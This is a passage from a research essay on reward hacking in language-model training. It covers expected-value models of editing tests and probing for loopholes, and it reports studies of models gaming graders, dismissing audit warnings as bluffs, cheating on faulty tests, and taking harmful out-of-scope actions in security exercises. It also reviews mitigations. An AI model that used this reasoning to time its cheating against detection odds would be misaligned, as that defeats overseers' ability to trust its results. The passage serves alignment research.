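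A model that edits whenever one particular sign is favourable earns 0.232 on average, much less than the 0.40 it would earn by never cheating. A model that edits only when all three signs are favourable earns 0.435. Training therefore favours weighing the signs together, although the advantage over never cheating is small and comes from only about 12% of environments.

Ordinary training may already produce something like this calculation. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) cites an Anthropic report that Claude Fable 5 increasingly tracked whether an environment could be exploited for reward, and that this could affect what the model did.

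### Testing a shortcut before using it

Sometimes the model can check whether a shortcut will work before trying it. For example, it could add a harmless comment to the test file, run the tests and see whether the comment is still there. An action like this, taken mainly for the information it provides, is called a probe.

Researchers study such choices as Bayes-adaptive decision problems, in which an agent does not know which of several possible environments it is in and updates its belief after each observation. *VariBAD* (2019) explains that the best policy depends on the agent's uncertainty as well as on the visible situation. Such a policy will give up some reward now for information that helps it get more later. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a driver on an unfamiliar race track who brakes a few times to find out how slippery it is, even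 though this slows the first attempt.

Information has value only if it could change what the agent does. *A Tutorial on Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2023) makes this point about exploration in general, arguing that it should reduce only the uncertainty that matters for future reward. A model that can easily fix a bug gains little by finding out whether it could have edited the tests.

Suppose edits earn a point in a quarter of environments and lose a point in the others, and honest work succeeds 40% of the time. Without a probe, editing earns 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 on average, so the model should work honestly and earn 0.40. With a free and perfectly reliable probe, it can edit where edits count and work honestly elsewhere:

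0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.40 = 0.55

The probe is worth 0.15, so the model should use it if the loss from the added time or risk is smaller than that. More generally, if a share *s* of environments reward the edit and editing without probing is worse than honest work, a perfect probe is worth *s*(1 − *h*). For an impossible bug in the same suite, the probe's value rises to 0.25.

Raising the penalty for a failed edit from one point to ten makes no difference here, because a model with a perfect probe never makes a failed edit. Making loopholes rarer does help, since the probe is worth just 0.03 if only 5% of environments reward the edit. The developer can also penalize the probe itself. If every trap has a one in five chance of detecting the probe and deducting a point, the average loss is 0.75 × 0.2 = 0.15, which cancels the gain.

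Penalties for failed edits do matter if the probe can be wrong. When the probe is right only 90% of the time, a positive result raises the chance of success to 75%. That is just enough to justify an edit when the penalty is one point, and the probe is worth 0.03. If the penalty is three points, even a positive result doesn't justify an edit, so the probe is worthless.

Probing also works only if the scoring program has already decided whether edits will count. If it decides at the start of a rollout, the model may be able to find out, but nothing the model does before the final submission can reveal a result that the program picks at random afterward.

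Whether training teaches a model to probe depends on whether it can memorize the answers instead. *Beyond Markovian* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) considers a puzzle with four equally likely solutions. A fixed policy finds the right one a quarter of the time, while a policy that tries them in turn and learns from each result always finds it. But if the same puzzles come up repeatedly in training, a model can do just as well by memorizing each solution, so ordinary reinforcement learning doesn't reward exploring over memorizing. In a small synthetic task, a model trained in the ordinary way memorized the training solutions and failed on new prompts, while one trained to weigh several hypotheses learned to switch when one of them failed.

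A suite of a few hundred fixed bugs could therefore teach a model which bugs reward an edit without teaching it to check. If the developer keeps changing which ones do, memorizing stops working and probing earns more reward. A model that relied on memory also needs to probe when it enters a new environment. Ghosh, Rahme and Kumar (2021) show in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult* that training on a limited set of environments leaves an agent uncertain about the relevant facts in a new one, even if it can see everything there.

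A model doesn't need to write out a calculation to do this. According to *Exploration in Approximate Hyper-State Space for Meta Reinforcement Learning* (2020), networks with a memory can learn to track a belief implicitly. The small puzzle-playing models that learned when to swap a key for a hammer also behaved much like a Bayesian player, although they produced no written reasoning. A developer who searched only the written reasoning for talk of odds and penalties could miss a model that had learned to respond to them.

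### Punishment as a price

Economists have long analysed law-breaking as a choice of this kind. The economist Gary Becker (1974), in *Crime and Punishment*, an essay first published in 1968, assumes that people commit an offence if they expect more benefit from it than from other uses of their time. If *c* is the chance of conviction, *Y* the gain from the offence and *f* the punishment, the expected benefit is

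*c* × *U*(*Y* − *f*) + (1 − *c*) × *U*(*Y*)

where *U* measures how much the offender values each outcome. For a model that edits its tests, *Y* is one point, *c* is the chance of failure, 1 − *q*, and *f* is the lost point plus the penalty, 1 + *L*. If *U* simply counts points, the formula gives the average reward for a shortcut, *q* − (1 − *q*)*L*.

An offender who is indifferent to risk responds only to the product of *c* and *f*. If an undetected edit earns one point and a caught edit loses one, getting caught leaves the model two points worse off. A monitor that catches 80% of edits then imposes an expected penalty of 0.8 × 2 = 1.6. If the monitor catches only 20% but a caught edit loses seven points, the expected penalty is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6. In both cases the edit earns −0.6 on average. Becker observes that society could then save money by convicting very few offenders and punishing them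 very severely. This might also appeal to a developer, since careful monitoring is expensive.

Rare, severe penalties are riskier with GRPO because rescaling the rewards within a group can cancel out the size of the penalty. With a 20% detection rate, groups that contain a single edit and no honest successes reinforce editing on average, even with a seven-point penalty. Becker reports that people with judicial experience commonly believe the likelihood of punishment deters more than its severity, and he infers that offenders must enjoy risk. In GRPO, the rescaling can produce the same pattern.

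Deterrence leaves the offender's motives unchanged. In Becker's account, some people become criminals because they stand to gain or lose different amounts than other people, not because they want different things. Suppose a model has learned to avoid edits because a monitor catches 80% of them and deducts a point. If it later believes that the detection rate is 20%, its expected reward from an edit is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, more than the 0.40 it expects from honest work, so it will break the rule if it follows rules only when that maximizes its expected reward.

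Besides incentives, Becker's model includes a person's willingness to break the law, and it allows that education may make people more law-abiding. For a language model, the equivalent would be training that makes it less willing to edit the tests, whatever the odds. Becker also denies that the theory requires perfect knowledge or very fast calculation. People can respond to incentives without doing the calculation, and so could a trained model.

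Penalties might even weaken other reasons for obeying a rule. In *Is a Fine Still a Price?*, Metcalf, Satterthwaite and colleagues describe a 2000 study in which Israeli daycare centres began fining parents who collected their children late, and lateness increased. The original researchers suggested that parents came to see the fine as the price of extra care, which replaced their earlier reasons for being on time. A French city that fined late parents did not see this effect, but it had explained the fine as a response to the trouble lateness caused staff. These results are about people, and penalties may not affect a model's existing reluctance to cheat in the same way.

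### Why a model might refuse without calculating

A model has no reason to calculate whether breaking a rule is worth it if the answer is always no. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* argues that developers don't need to close every loophole, as long as they usually catch and punish cheating and no recognizable group of tasks reliably rewards it. This matters because Anthropic flagged more than 10% of its own training environments for faults, including reward hacking. The article compares this approach to ordinary policing and suggests running sting operations in environments that models have exploited before.

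Under those conditions, refusing outright can earn more than calculating carefully. If an honest attempt earns 0.40 and an edit averages −0.5, a model that calculates each time might lose 0.01 to a penalty for long answers. It might also wrongly decide to edit in 2% of rollouts, which would lower its average reward by another 0.018. It would then average 0.372, compared with 0.40 for a model that never considered editing.

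The unused calculation might also disappear. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* makes a similar point about models that seek reward only as a means to some long-term goal. If training never gives such a model a reason to act differently from one that simply seeks reward, the extra reasoning may fade.

However, calculating may take almost no extra computation. A model that calculates quickly and accurately would reach the same decision as one that refuses outright, so training on the outcome could not distinguish between them. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* acknowledges that a model that doesn't cheat in training may never cheat, or may cheat only when the incentives favour it.

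Another objection is that a model may learn simple habits before it learns to calculate whether breaking a rule is worth it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* points out that many models probably finish training without trying some of the reward hacks that would have earned reward. Early penalties may also stop a model from looking for hacks before it finds the best ones. Habits tied to particular situations are also faster than general reasoning about reward, and often more reliable.

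A model can cheat out of habit, just as it can be honest out of habit. The exploit that Khalifa and colleagues built into their number puzzles always worked, so a model that used it habitually would have earned as much reward as one that calculated whether to use it. Højmark and colleagues distinguish reward hacking from reward-seeking, which means acting on beliefs about what the grader rewards. A model might skip every difficult test out of habit without thinking about reward, while a reward-seeking model might behave well because it expects good behaviour to score highly.

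Variety in training environments is the main reason to expect general reasoning to replace habits. When a model has no suitable habit for a new environment but can work out what would score well, training rewards that reasoning. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* compares this to how language models learn general patterns instead of memorizing each text. But if developers use only a few kinds of scoring, one habit for each kind may be enough.

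*Physics of RL* turns this into a simple mathematical model. In each environment, the average reward is

*R* = *z* × *S* + (1 − *z*) × *H*

where *z* is the share of rollouts in which the model reasons about reward, *S* is the average reward when it does, and *H* is the average reward when it relies on local habits. If *S* is larger than *H*, training raises *z*. Meanwhile the habits improve with practice, and if *H* catches up while *z* is still small, reasoning about reward never takes over.

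Training in more environments can favor reasoning about reward over habits. If that reasoning carries over from one environment to another but habits do not, practice anywhere improves the reasoning everywhere, while each habit improves only in its own environment. In the simulations, reward-seeking took over once there were enough environments, and it needed more of them if it started out rarer. This result depends on the assumption about what carries over, and the author warns against taking the details too seriously. A commenter noted that arithmetic probably carries over well too, though it isn't a form of reward-seeking. The same is true of a rule such as "never edit the tests", so the variety of environments alone does not determine which general pattern becomes dominant.

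Finally, a model may refuse to cheat for reasons it did not learn from rewards. It learns about honesty from human writing, and developers train many models on descriptions of the character they want. If a model never cheats during training, there is no cheating to reinforce.

In practice, the chance of cheating is rarely exactly zero. A model that cheats once in 10,000 rollouts will cheat about 100 times in a million, and some of those cheats may be accidents that its values don't prevent. The character training described in *It's Just a Small Weapon* did not stop reward hacking in environments that rewarded it. Good values are more likely to hold where most shortcuts fail, because the rewards then also discourage cheating, but the remaining loopholes still reward it.

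Training might also change what the model believes about the rule instead of how much it cares about following it. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* gives the example of a well-meaning model that loses reward because it won't hardcode the answer to a faulty test, and that may come to believe its developers want hardcoded answers. With mixed payoffs, a model could similarly conclude that edits are allowed wherever they earn reward. It would then cheat selectively while believing that it was following the rules. Clearer instructions might correct this, though they would not have the same effect on a model that was weighing whether breaking the rule is worth it.

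### Reward-seeking where cheating is impossible

Removing every profitable shortcut might not prevent a model from learning to think about reward. *Anthropic has some alignment problems* suggests that current training probably leads towards reward-seeking even in environments where cheating is impossible, because thinking about the grader is a quick way to earn the intended reward.

Suppose a bug report does not say whether a program should return an error or an empty list when it receives no data, and hidden tests accept only one of these. A model that estimates what the tests are likely to check will pass more often than one that estimates only what the user would prefer. This breaks no rule, but it gives the model practice at the kind of estimate it would need to exploit a loophole. Højmark and colleagues show where this can lead. When a version of an OpenAI model from late in its training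 was asked for a random odd number, and a stray block of text indicated that a grader rewarded even ones, the model answered 4.

Evidence from inside a model suggests that awareness of a grader may arise in many kinds of training, but that a model learns to act on it mainly where the grader can be fooled. To examine coding environments used in training, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) used a tool that translates a model's internal activity into short descriptions. The model often registered that a grader existed without writing this down, usually as a passive belief. Signs that it was considering how to satisfy the grader appeared almost only in environments that Anthropic had already classed as at high risk of grader exploitation. The tool can produce false descriptions, and the analysis used a different version of the model from the one released.

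## Do current models change their behaviour with the odds of being caught?

Many current models change their behaviour with the odds of being caught, but not in the orderly way that the expected-value account predicts. In that account, as in Becker's model of crime, cheating stops being worthwhile once the chance of detection passes a limit set by the payoff threshold. If honest work succeeds 40% of the time, the limit is 30% when a caught cheat loses one point and 15% when it loses three. A model with exact values for these numbers would switch from always cheating to never cheating at the limit. Real models have only estimates, which vary between attempts, so across many attempts cheating should fall smoothly as detection becomes more likely or the penalty grows.

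### A stated audit rate

The post *a toy environment for exploring reasoning about reward* describes a task in which the model only has to output a number. A hint in the prompt indicates that an odd number earns reward, which conflicts with the user's instruction. The gaming rate is the share of attempts in which the model follows the hint.

The researchers compared the released o3 with two versions from its reinforcement learning on capabilities, one early and one late, both from before any safety training. OpenAI had already found that reasoning about grading and oversight increased during this stage. The late version followed the hint more often than the other two under every wording of the instructions.

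The model was responding to the meaning of the hint. It ignored the hint when the label was "cost" or "loss", but followed it more and more over training when the label was "score" or "grade". By the end of this stage, it could decode a hint written in a notoriously unreadable programming language, using only its own reasoning, and then follow it. Confusion about the user's wishes doesn't explain this, because the version from late in training still sometimes followed the hint even when the prompt said emphatically that this was unwanted and misaligned.

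The researchers then added a line saying that a certain percentage of responses would be checked for compliance with the user's instructions. The model followed the hint somewhat less at higher percentages, but it sometimes still followed it when a check was almost certain.

This surprised the researchers, but it may be consistent with expected-value reasoning. The line states the chance of being checked but no penalty. If obeying the user earns nothing and a caught violation goes unrewarded, *h* and *L* are both zero, and following the hint has the higher expected reward at any audit rate below 100%. If a caught violation loses a point, the model should stop following the hint at 50%. We don't know which of these the model assumed.

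Another version of the prompt warned that a human would read the reasoning behind every response that broke the user's instructions. The late version of the model still followed the hint in some attempts. In its reasoning, it often dismissed the warning as a bluff, for example because the dataset was too large for anyone to review.

A model that ignores a warning because it doubts it can still be weighing the odds of being caught. Suppose it sees a one in ten chance that a stated 90% audit rate is real, and assumes that otherwise nobody checks. It would then estimate its chance of being caught at 9%, low enough to make cheating worthwhile in many cases. But the model may instead have already been inclined to follow the hint and looked for a reason to dismiss the threat.

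### What the commenters disagreed about

Commenters on the post disagreed about the motive behind this behaviour. One thought that only a model seeking reward in the current task for its own sake would follow the hint, because a model with hidden long-term aims would avoid exposing itself over something so trivial. On this view, the environment works as a kind of honesty test.

Another participant, who had studied o3's reasoning, replied that the model often concluded, after very convoluted thinking, that nobody would catch it or that the developers intended the behaviour. It had not yet had safety training, so it had little reason to expect serious consequences if caught. The model might even be right, since the participant doubted that developers would heavily retrain a model for cheating on a toy task. On this view, a model with long-term aims could also follow the hint, because it would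 expect to lose very little if caught.

They also disagreed about why the released o3 follows the hint less often. The first commenter guessed that OpenAI had not trained o3 on environments like this one, so the improvement was probably not just o3 getting better at hiding reward hacking. The second was willing to bet that o3 relies heavily on recognizing an alignment test here, because o3 discusses this at length in its reasoning, but had not run an experiment to confirm it.

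### When breaking a rule has a price

Okamoto, Erol and Erol (2026), in *Why Do AI Agents Break Rules?*, varied both how likely the models were to be caught and how large the penalty would be. Twelve models acted as a company's purchasing assistant and recommended one of five suppliers of printer toner. The cheapest supplier charged $2,800 and delivered in two days, but lacked the environmental certificate that a state regulation required. The cheapest certified supplier charged $5,200 and took a week, so obeying the regulation cost the company at least $2,400 more.

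Some prompts mentioned no fine. The others described an audit as "unlikely but possible" with a fine of $2,400, "possible" with a fine of $4,800, or "likely" with a fine of $7,200. The researchers assume these phrases mean probabilities of 20%, 50% and 80%, which would make the expected fines $480, $2,400 and $5,760. An assistant that cared only about cost would break the rule under the small fine, be indifferent under the medium one and obey under the large one.

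The prompts also presented the regulation in three ways. The table shows how often the assistant chose a certified supplier, averaged over the twelve models:

| What the prompt said about the regulation | No fine mentioned | Small fine | Medium fine | Large fine |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It requires certified suppliers | 98% | 84% | 95% | 99% |
| It exists | 70% | 45% | 84% | 92% |
| It exists, but following it is optional | 15% | 34% | 56% | 73% |

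When following the regulation was optional, compliance rose steadily with the expected fine, much as the expected-value account predicts. When following it was required, the models nearly always complied when there was no fine, and a small fine made them *less* likely to comply. Five of the twelve models still complied every time, but compliance fell from 100% to 34% in Gemini 3 Flash and from 100% to 48% in Gemma 4.

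Deterrence might explain this drop, although Okamoto and colleagues argue that it cannot and compare the drop with the Israeli daycare centres where fines made parents arrive later. A model told only that the law requires certified suppliers may assume a severe penalty, and telling it that audits are unlikely and the fine is $2,400 would then lower the expected penalty. The drop in the second row has another possible cause, because only the prompt without a fine included the statement that the legal department wanted staff to be aware of the regulation.

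If models treat a fine as a price, they should comply less when the prompt gives it a commercial name. The evidence for this is mixed. Under the medium fine, Gemini complied 64% of the time when the prompt called the payment a "fine", 28% when it used "charge", and 60% when it used "surcharge".

OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B responded to fines only when the regulation was optional. When the regulation required a certified supplier, the model chose one every time, with or without a fine. When the regulation was optional, it never chose one if there was no fine, but did so 74% of the time with a small fine and every time with a larger one.

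### Authority and social norms

The study also tested two other explanations of why people obey rules: that they accept the authority behind a rule (legitimacy theory), and that they follow what others do or approve of (theories of social norms).

The wording results support the first of these for some models. Compliance fell by 40 to 68 percentage points in Grok 4.1 Fast, Gemma 4 and GLM 4.7 Flash when a neutral statement that the regulation existed replaced the requirement, even though neither prompt mentioned a fine.

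With a small fine and a neutral statement of the regulation, Grok complied 8% of the time. Compliance rose to 92% when the user mentioned that another office had just been fined, which fits deterrence because the news makes enforcement more believable. But compliance also rose, to 68%, when the prompt instead said that local groups had criticized companies for using uncertified suppliers, although this carried no extra penalty.

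The strongest evidence that models don't calculate carefully comes from a test in which a board policy told the assistant to minimize costs and to disregard a fine if the expected fine was smaller than the extra cost of complying. Under the large fine, a certified supplier was the cheaper choice if the chance of an audit was above one in three, and the prompt called an audit likely. The assistant should therefore have complied under the board's rule, but it did so in only 29% of attempts on average, compared with 92% without the policy. Many models apparently responded to the emphasis on saving money without working out which option was cheaper.

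The study includes 48,953 usable trials, but each combination of model and prompt had at most 25, so differences of a few points for one model mean little. The likelihood of an audit and the size of the fine rose together, so the results can't show which mattered more. The company would pay the fine, so a model could weigh it on the user's behalf without caring whether anyone caught the model itself. The twelve models do not include the strongest ones of late 2026.

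### A human auditor

For *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control*, Ozer and Nti (2026) wrote 20 small Python tasks to test whether agents cheat. Each task had five tests, one of which contradicted the written specification. They told the agent to follow the specification and leave the test file alone, but also that the task would be accepted when all tests passed. Cheating meant editing the test file or writing code that passed the faulty test.

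In half of the episodes, the prompt added that a human auditor would review every file change. Each figure in the table comes from 60 episodes per model:

| Model | Cheating without the auditor | Cheating with the auditor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 97% | 75% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 67% | 63% |
| Qwen3.7-Plus | 68% | 70% |
| Kimi K3 | 95% | 43% |
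| Gemini 3.6 Flash | 100% | 100% |

The researchers preregistered their analysis of the first five models. Across those models' 600 episodes, the odds of cheating were about 40% lower with the auditor, but the difference was not statistically significant. The researchers added Kimi and Gemini later, and Kimi showed the largest effect of any model. The reductions for Kimi and GPT-5.6 are unlikely to be due to chance, although the comparisons for single models were exploratory.

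The auditor changed some models' reasoning without changing their behaviour. The share of cheating episodes in which the model considered detection rose from 18% to 53% for DeepSeek and from 17% to 62% for Qwen. In one episode, Qwen edited the test file after reasoning that a human auditor would understand why the fix was necessary.

Models' statements about deterrence are also a poor guide to how they respond to it. In a separate set of written dilemmas, the researchers asked models to imagine having human impulses. DeepSeek and Qwen sometimes gave the risk of being caught as their main reason for refusing a shortcut. GPT-5.6 never did, and based 88 of its 100 refusals on moral grounds. Yet on the programming tasks, the auditor reduced GPT-5.6's cheating and had no clear effect on DeepSeek's or Qwen's.

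Pressure also had an uneven effect. Among the three registered models that cheated, a history of criticized failures raised cheating from 68% to 86%, while a threat of shutdown left it almost unchanged at 67%.

### One sentence that stopped the cheating

Ozer and Nti then added a sentence to the prompt telling the agent that if a test contradicted the specification, it should follow the specification, leave the test failing and explain the conflict, and that reporting the conflict was an acceptable outcome. They ran all seven models on the 20 tasks, with and without a history of failure, for 280 episodes. No model cheated, and the agent reported the faulty test in 279 episodes. Without the added sentence, the five models that cheated had done so in 88% of the matching episodes.

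Ozer and Nti conclude that a clear rule worked better than the threat of review. This was another exploratory test, but the effect is about as large as it could be. It suggests that much of the earlier cheating came from instructions that gave the models two goals without saying which mattered more. But in 97% of the earlier cheating episodes, the models had recognized the conflict in their reasoning, and in 34% they had called their own approach a hack or cheating.

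The new sentence also changed the payoffs. Before it was added, an honest agent failed a test and apparently failed the task, so *h* looked close to zero. Once reporting the conflict was acceptable, honesty looked certain to succeed. If *h* is 1, cheating is never better, whatever the chance of detection. A model that followed the rule on principle would therefore have stopped cheating, and so would one that aimed only for a good score.

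### Changing what a model believes about the grader

The odds of punishment can deter a model only if it is disposed to avoid punishment. Højmark and colleagues study a related question by measuring how far a model's behaviour depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. They developed their method mainly on harmless questions of coding style, then applied it to broken promises in an experiment with o3.

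For example, a Python program can build a list in a single expression, called a comprehension, or with a loop. The researchers again train two copies of a model on invented documents. In the first copy's documents, the grader prefers comprehensions and users prefer loops. In the second copy's documents, these preferences are reversed. Both copies then write code, and the measure is

grader gap = share of comprehensions in the first copy − share of comprehensions in the second copy

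A positive gap means the model favours the grader over users. The researchers use the same method to compare the grader with OpenAI's leadership and with a fictional EU law.

Describing two opposing preferences solves a problem from early trials, in which the documents described only one party's preference and models inferred from it what others wanted. One model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that EU law favoured comprehensions, decided that the leadership would agree and started using them.

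The researchers applied the method to four versions of o3 from different points in its reinforcement learning on capabilities, making 36 retrained copies of each. The grader gap, averaged over 14 coding tests, grew from the earliest version to the latest, whichever party they compared the grader with. The gaps between the other parties changed much less. The increase in the grader gap was clear on short Python problems and on the promise task, but weaker and less certain on two of the other tests.

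To check the method, the researchers trained three versions of gpt-oss-120b: one to please users, one to please the grader and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python problems, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please. On three other tests, it wrongly suggested that the user-pleasing version slightly favoured the grader, perhaps because the original model already did.

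They also tested two models that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on coding tasks by modifying the test files. On short Python problems, the average grader gap was 86 percentage points in the cheating version of gpt-oss-120b and 33 in the original. In Kimi K2.5, the gap rose only from 2 points to 15. The invented documents never mentioned the exploits, so learning to cheat had apparently made the models more responsive to the grader's preferences in general.

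The evidence about o3 comes from a single training run and mostly short tasks. The documents may also change more than the intended belief. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version of o3 below its original rate, probably by making honesty more prominent, so the gap between the copies is more informative than either rate alone. The method needed a lot of adjustment, so a small gap in a new model might only mean that the documents failed to instil the belief.

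These experiments changed what the grader rewarded but not its chance of catching a violation. They show that reward affects a model's choices, but they don't show whether the model treats a 20% chance of detection differently from an 80% chance.

### Whether uncertain payoffs caused the sensitivity

The studies of purchasing assistants and faulty tests show that some finished models respond to the threat of detection or punishment. These studies can't show what caused that response, because the models differ in size, data, training methods and much else. Okamoto and colleagues found that developers' descriptions of how they trained their models did not predict which models would comply.

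Comparing versions of one model gives better evidence about the effects of training. As o3's reinforcement learning continued, its behaviour depended more on what it believed the grader rewarded, but in the number task it became less responsive to threats of review. These changes could both occur if training taught the model to pursue reward but gave it little reason to believe that a threatened audit would reduce that reward. If so, pursuing reward and responding to the odds of detection can develop separately.

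Neither comparison isolates the effect of uncertain payoffs. OpenAI's training environments may well have contained some shortcuts that worked and others that failed, but the researchers had no second version of o3 trained on a different mixture. Redwood's models allow a cleaner comparison because each has an unmodified original. Their training rewarded any solution that passed the tests, even when it passed because the model had changed the tests. Sensitivity to the grader can therefore grow without anyone deliberately making payoffs uncertain, but the comparison cannot show whether uncertainty would have increased it further.

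## How could failing shortcuts be built into training, and how could the idea be tested?

Developers could plant failing shortcuts among ordinary tasks, but the published proposals usually also reward better behavior, such as reporting the loophole or admitting failure. How a shortcut's chance of success alone affects what a model learns is still an open question. A small team could test most of this in an existing open environment for under $20,000.

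### Matching environments with and without the loophole

In *Recontextualization Mitigates Specification Gaming Without Modifying the Specification*, Azarbal, Gillioz and colleagues (2025) have a model write answers under a prompt that discourages cheating. They then train it on those answers as though it had written them under a prompt that tolerates or requests cheating, so the model practises behaving well even when the prompt invites it to cheat.

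Readers of that work suggested doing the same with environments. In the running example, the model would first work on a bug with the test file locked. The developer would then train the model to give the same answer with the file unlocked. This needs no monitor or penalty, because the model can't edit the tests while it is producing the answer.

However, the model never sees an edit fail, so it may learn to act as if the test file did not exist, rather than to notice the file and leave it alone. This could cause trouble when a user asks for new tests. The recorded attempts may also make no sense in the unlocked version, for instance if the model was responding to an access error that the unlocked version would not produce. If the developer trains on every attempt without scoring it, the model gets no better at fixing bugs.

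A developer could instead use both versions in ordinary reinforcement learning, with some unlocked files as traps and others as working loopholes. The model might then learn to tell them apart. *It's Just a Small Weapon* shows how quickly a model can learn such a distinction. The researchers gave gpt-oss-20b each harmful request twice, once as written and once reworded as a maths problem. They rewarded answers to the reworded version and penalized answers to the plain one. Within 60 steps, harmful answers to new maths-style requests rose from 8% to 82%, while harmful answers to plain requests hardly increased.

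Recontextualization also makes training less effective when the reward is already good. Azarbal and colleagues trained a model with a lie detector that caught 95% of lies. Ordinary training reduced deception from 11.2% to 4.4%, while recontextualized training reduced it only to 6.0%. With a detector that caught 70% of lies, recontextualization did better than ordinary training.

### Paying the model to report loopholes

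Another proposal, so far untested, gives the model a way to report that a task is open to cheating. An accepted report earns slightly more than a correct solution, say 1.1 points. To prove its case, the model describes the exploit and submits two nearly identical wrong answers, one of which passes because it uses the exploit. Several AI judges check the report, and a human expert confirms it.

The training suite would also include two kinds of planted environment. The first kind is secure, and a model loses reward for reporting a loophole in it. The second kind has a known loophole. Reporting it earns the usual bonus, but passing the task triggers an investigation, and a model that cheated receives a severe penalty.

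Suppose an edit always works on an accidental loophole, and the judges accept a true report with probability *r*. After a rejected report, the model has to attempt the task without the option to report, and honest work succeeds 40% of the time. Reporting is then better than cheating if

1.1*r* + 0.4(1 − *r*) > 1

which requires *r* to be above about 86%. Judges will probably find obscure loopholes harder to confirm than planted ones. The model could therefore learn to report the obvious loopholes and keep using the obscure ones.

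Without the secure environments, a model would lose nothing when a report was rejected, so it might as well report every task. Even with them, the bonus rewards the model for looking for exploits before it starts work, which could make it better at cheating in settings with no way to report. A model that could have fixed the bug may also stop after reporting, and it misses that practice unless it has to attempt the task as well. Experts have to spend time checking reports, and if a model turns out to have already exploited a loophole many times, the developer might have to restart from an earlier version.

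### Tasks where admitting failure scores best

Anthropic already uses a simpler design. It adds a legitimate obstacle that makes an ordinary task impossible, and rewards the model only for accepting failure without trying to get around the obstacle.

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real computer systems during misconfigured security exercises. The most serious involved Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic had trained one version of that model with a few of these impossible tasks and another without them. It released the version without them, partly because of weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazy and partly because employees found that version much more usable. Its training also penalized unnecessary questions, so dropping the tasks may not explain why employees preferred it. Anthropic now considers dropping the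 tasks a mistake.

A later experiment started from a version of Mythos 5 partway through training and added more environments designed to teach good behaviour. Anthropic scored biased reasoning, in which a model makes excuses for ignoring inconvenient rules or evidence, from 1 to 10. The median was 6 at the starting point, 2 after training with the extra environments and 4 in the released model. The impossible tasks were only some of the extra environments, so their contribution is unknown, and the score measured biased reasoning rather than cheating.

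The fear of laziness has a basis in the payoffs. Let *u* be the share of impossible tasks, and suppose the model cannot tell them from the rest. Giving up at once earns *u* on average, and honest work earns (1 − *u*)*h*, so giving up is better when

*u* > *h* / (1 + *h*)

If the model solves 40% of the possible tasks, giving up becomes the better policy once 29% of tasks are impossible. If it solves only 5%, that threshold falls to just under 5%. Developers can avoid this by choosing an obstacle the model will find by working honestly, such as a missing password, so that it can try first and stop when it has a reason. Models can also invent excuses to give up, which happened in 18.6% of the Mythos 5 training episodes that Anthropic flagged for biased reasoning.

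The model also needs a way to stop. In one of the four incidents, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 accidentally cut off its own target and tried to abort the exercise, but the command did not work. The model tried to give up seven more times, and during the same run it broke into a third party's system.

### Finding and removing loopholes

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes the more common approach of repairing environments. In February 2026 the company discarded three days of training on Claude Mythos Preview after the model began writing notes to an imaginary reviewer and adding excessive disclaimers to exploit a reward for honesty. By spring, Anthropic was producing environments faster than it could check them. It stopped all changes for about a month in April, rebuilt its review process and required every repaired environment to pass a new review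 before use.

Some faults still got through. Human reviewers had dismissed some correct warnings from automated monitors as false alarms. Other developers have had similar trouble. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a report on a language model trained partly on software repair, describes agents that found the published fix for a bug instead of working it out. A deliberate search then found many exploits that the team had not seen in training and that its existing clean-up did not cover.

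Repairing loopholes keeps the full training signal for honest work and adds no artificial traps for a model to recognize. But it gives the model no practice at leaving an available shortcut alone, and the loopholes that remain still earn reward. A developer could combine the two approaches by turning some repaired environments into traps, which would look like real loopholes because they used to be. The developer would leave the opening visible but restore the original tests before scoring.

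Anthropic also added a test that repair alone would not provide. The model has to retrieve a secret from a simulated computer, but can do so only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of 150 runs, compared with 31% for Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. An automated auditor was trying to provoke such actions, so these rates are probably higher than a fixed test would give. The newer models took those actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

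### Telling the model that the shortcut is allowed

Inoculation prompting leaves the loophole open and permits the shortcut, but only in the training prompts. Because the shortcut is permitted, rewarding it reinforces following the prompt rather than breaking a rule.

Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, tested this by training models to imitate examples. In one experiment, they trained Qwen 2 7B on programming solutions that all hard-coded the answer to a visible test, and added a request for that kind of code to the training prompts. When later prompted without the request, the model cheated less than one trained on the same solutions with ordinary prompts. With two of the four wordings of the request, it also solved problems better than before training.

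Wichers and colleagues think the prompt leaves training with less to change, because a model that already cheats when asked can match the examples without becoming more inclined to cheat in general. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) similarly describes the method as cutting the link between flawed rewards and later behaviour. In a discussion titled *Inoculation prompting*, someone who worked on the project says instead that the prompt makes the model behave *worse* than the examples, so imitating them does not strengthen a cheating character. Both accounts fit the finding that prompts which produced more bad behaviour before training usually gave better protection.

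The training prompt may instead be just another cue, in which case the model would have learned where to cheat, as in the discrimination hypothesis. Riché and Warncke (2026), in *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, found that even an arbitrary fixed prompt can stop a trait from spreading to situations without that prompt. Dubiński and colleagues found that inoculated models could still misbehave when a later prompt resembled the training prompt in form, even if it had the opposite meaning. Training on the model's own answers, or including its reasoning, reduced the problem but did not remove it.

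Results in reinforcement learning are mixed. Khalifa and colleagues almost eliminated cheating on number puzzles by removing the note about the loophole after training. *Steering RL Training* reports only partial protection for Qwen3-4B on programming problems. Some runs ended with little cheating and others with nearly as much as without the prompt, and the wording that protected best also harmed coding performance most. The permission probably has to be in the prompt. *Shallow Beliefs* trained a model on about 56,000 documents that presented reward hacking as compatible with good behaviour, but this did not prevent wider misalignment once the model learned to cheat.

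### An experiment that varies the payoff

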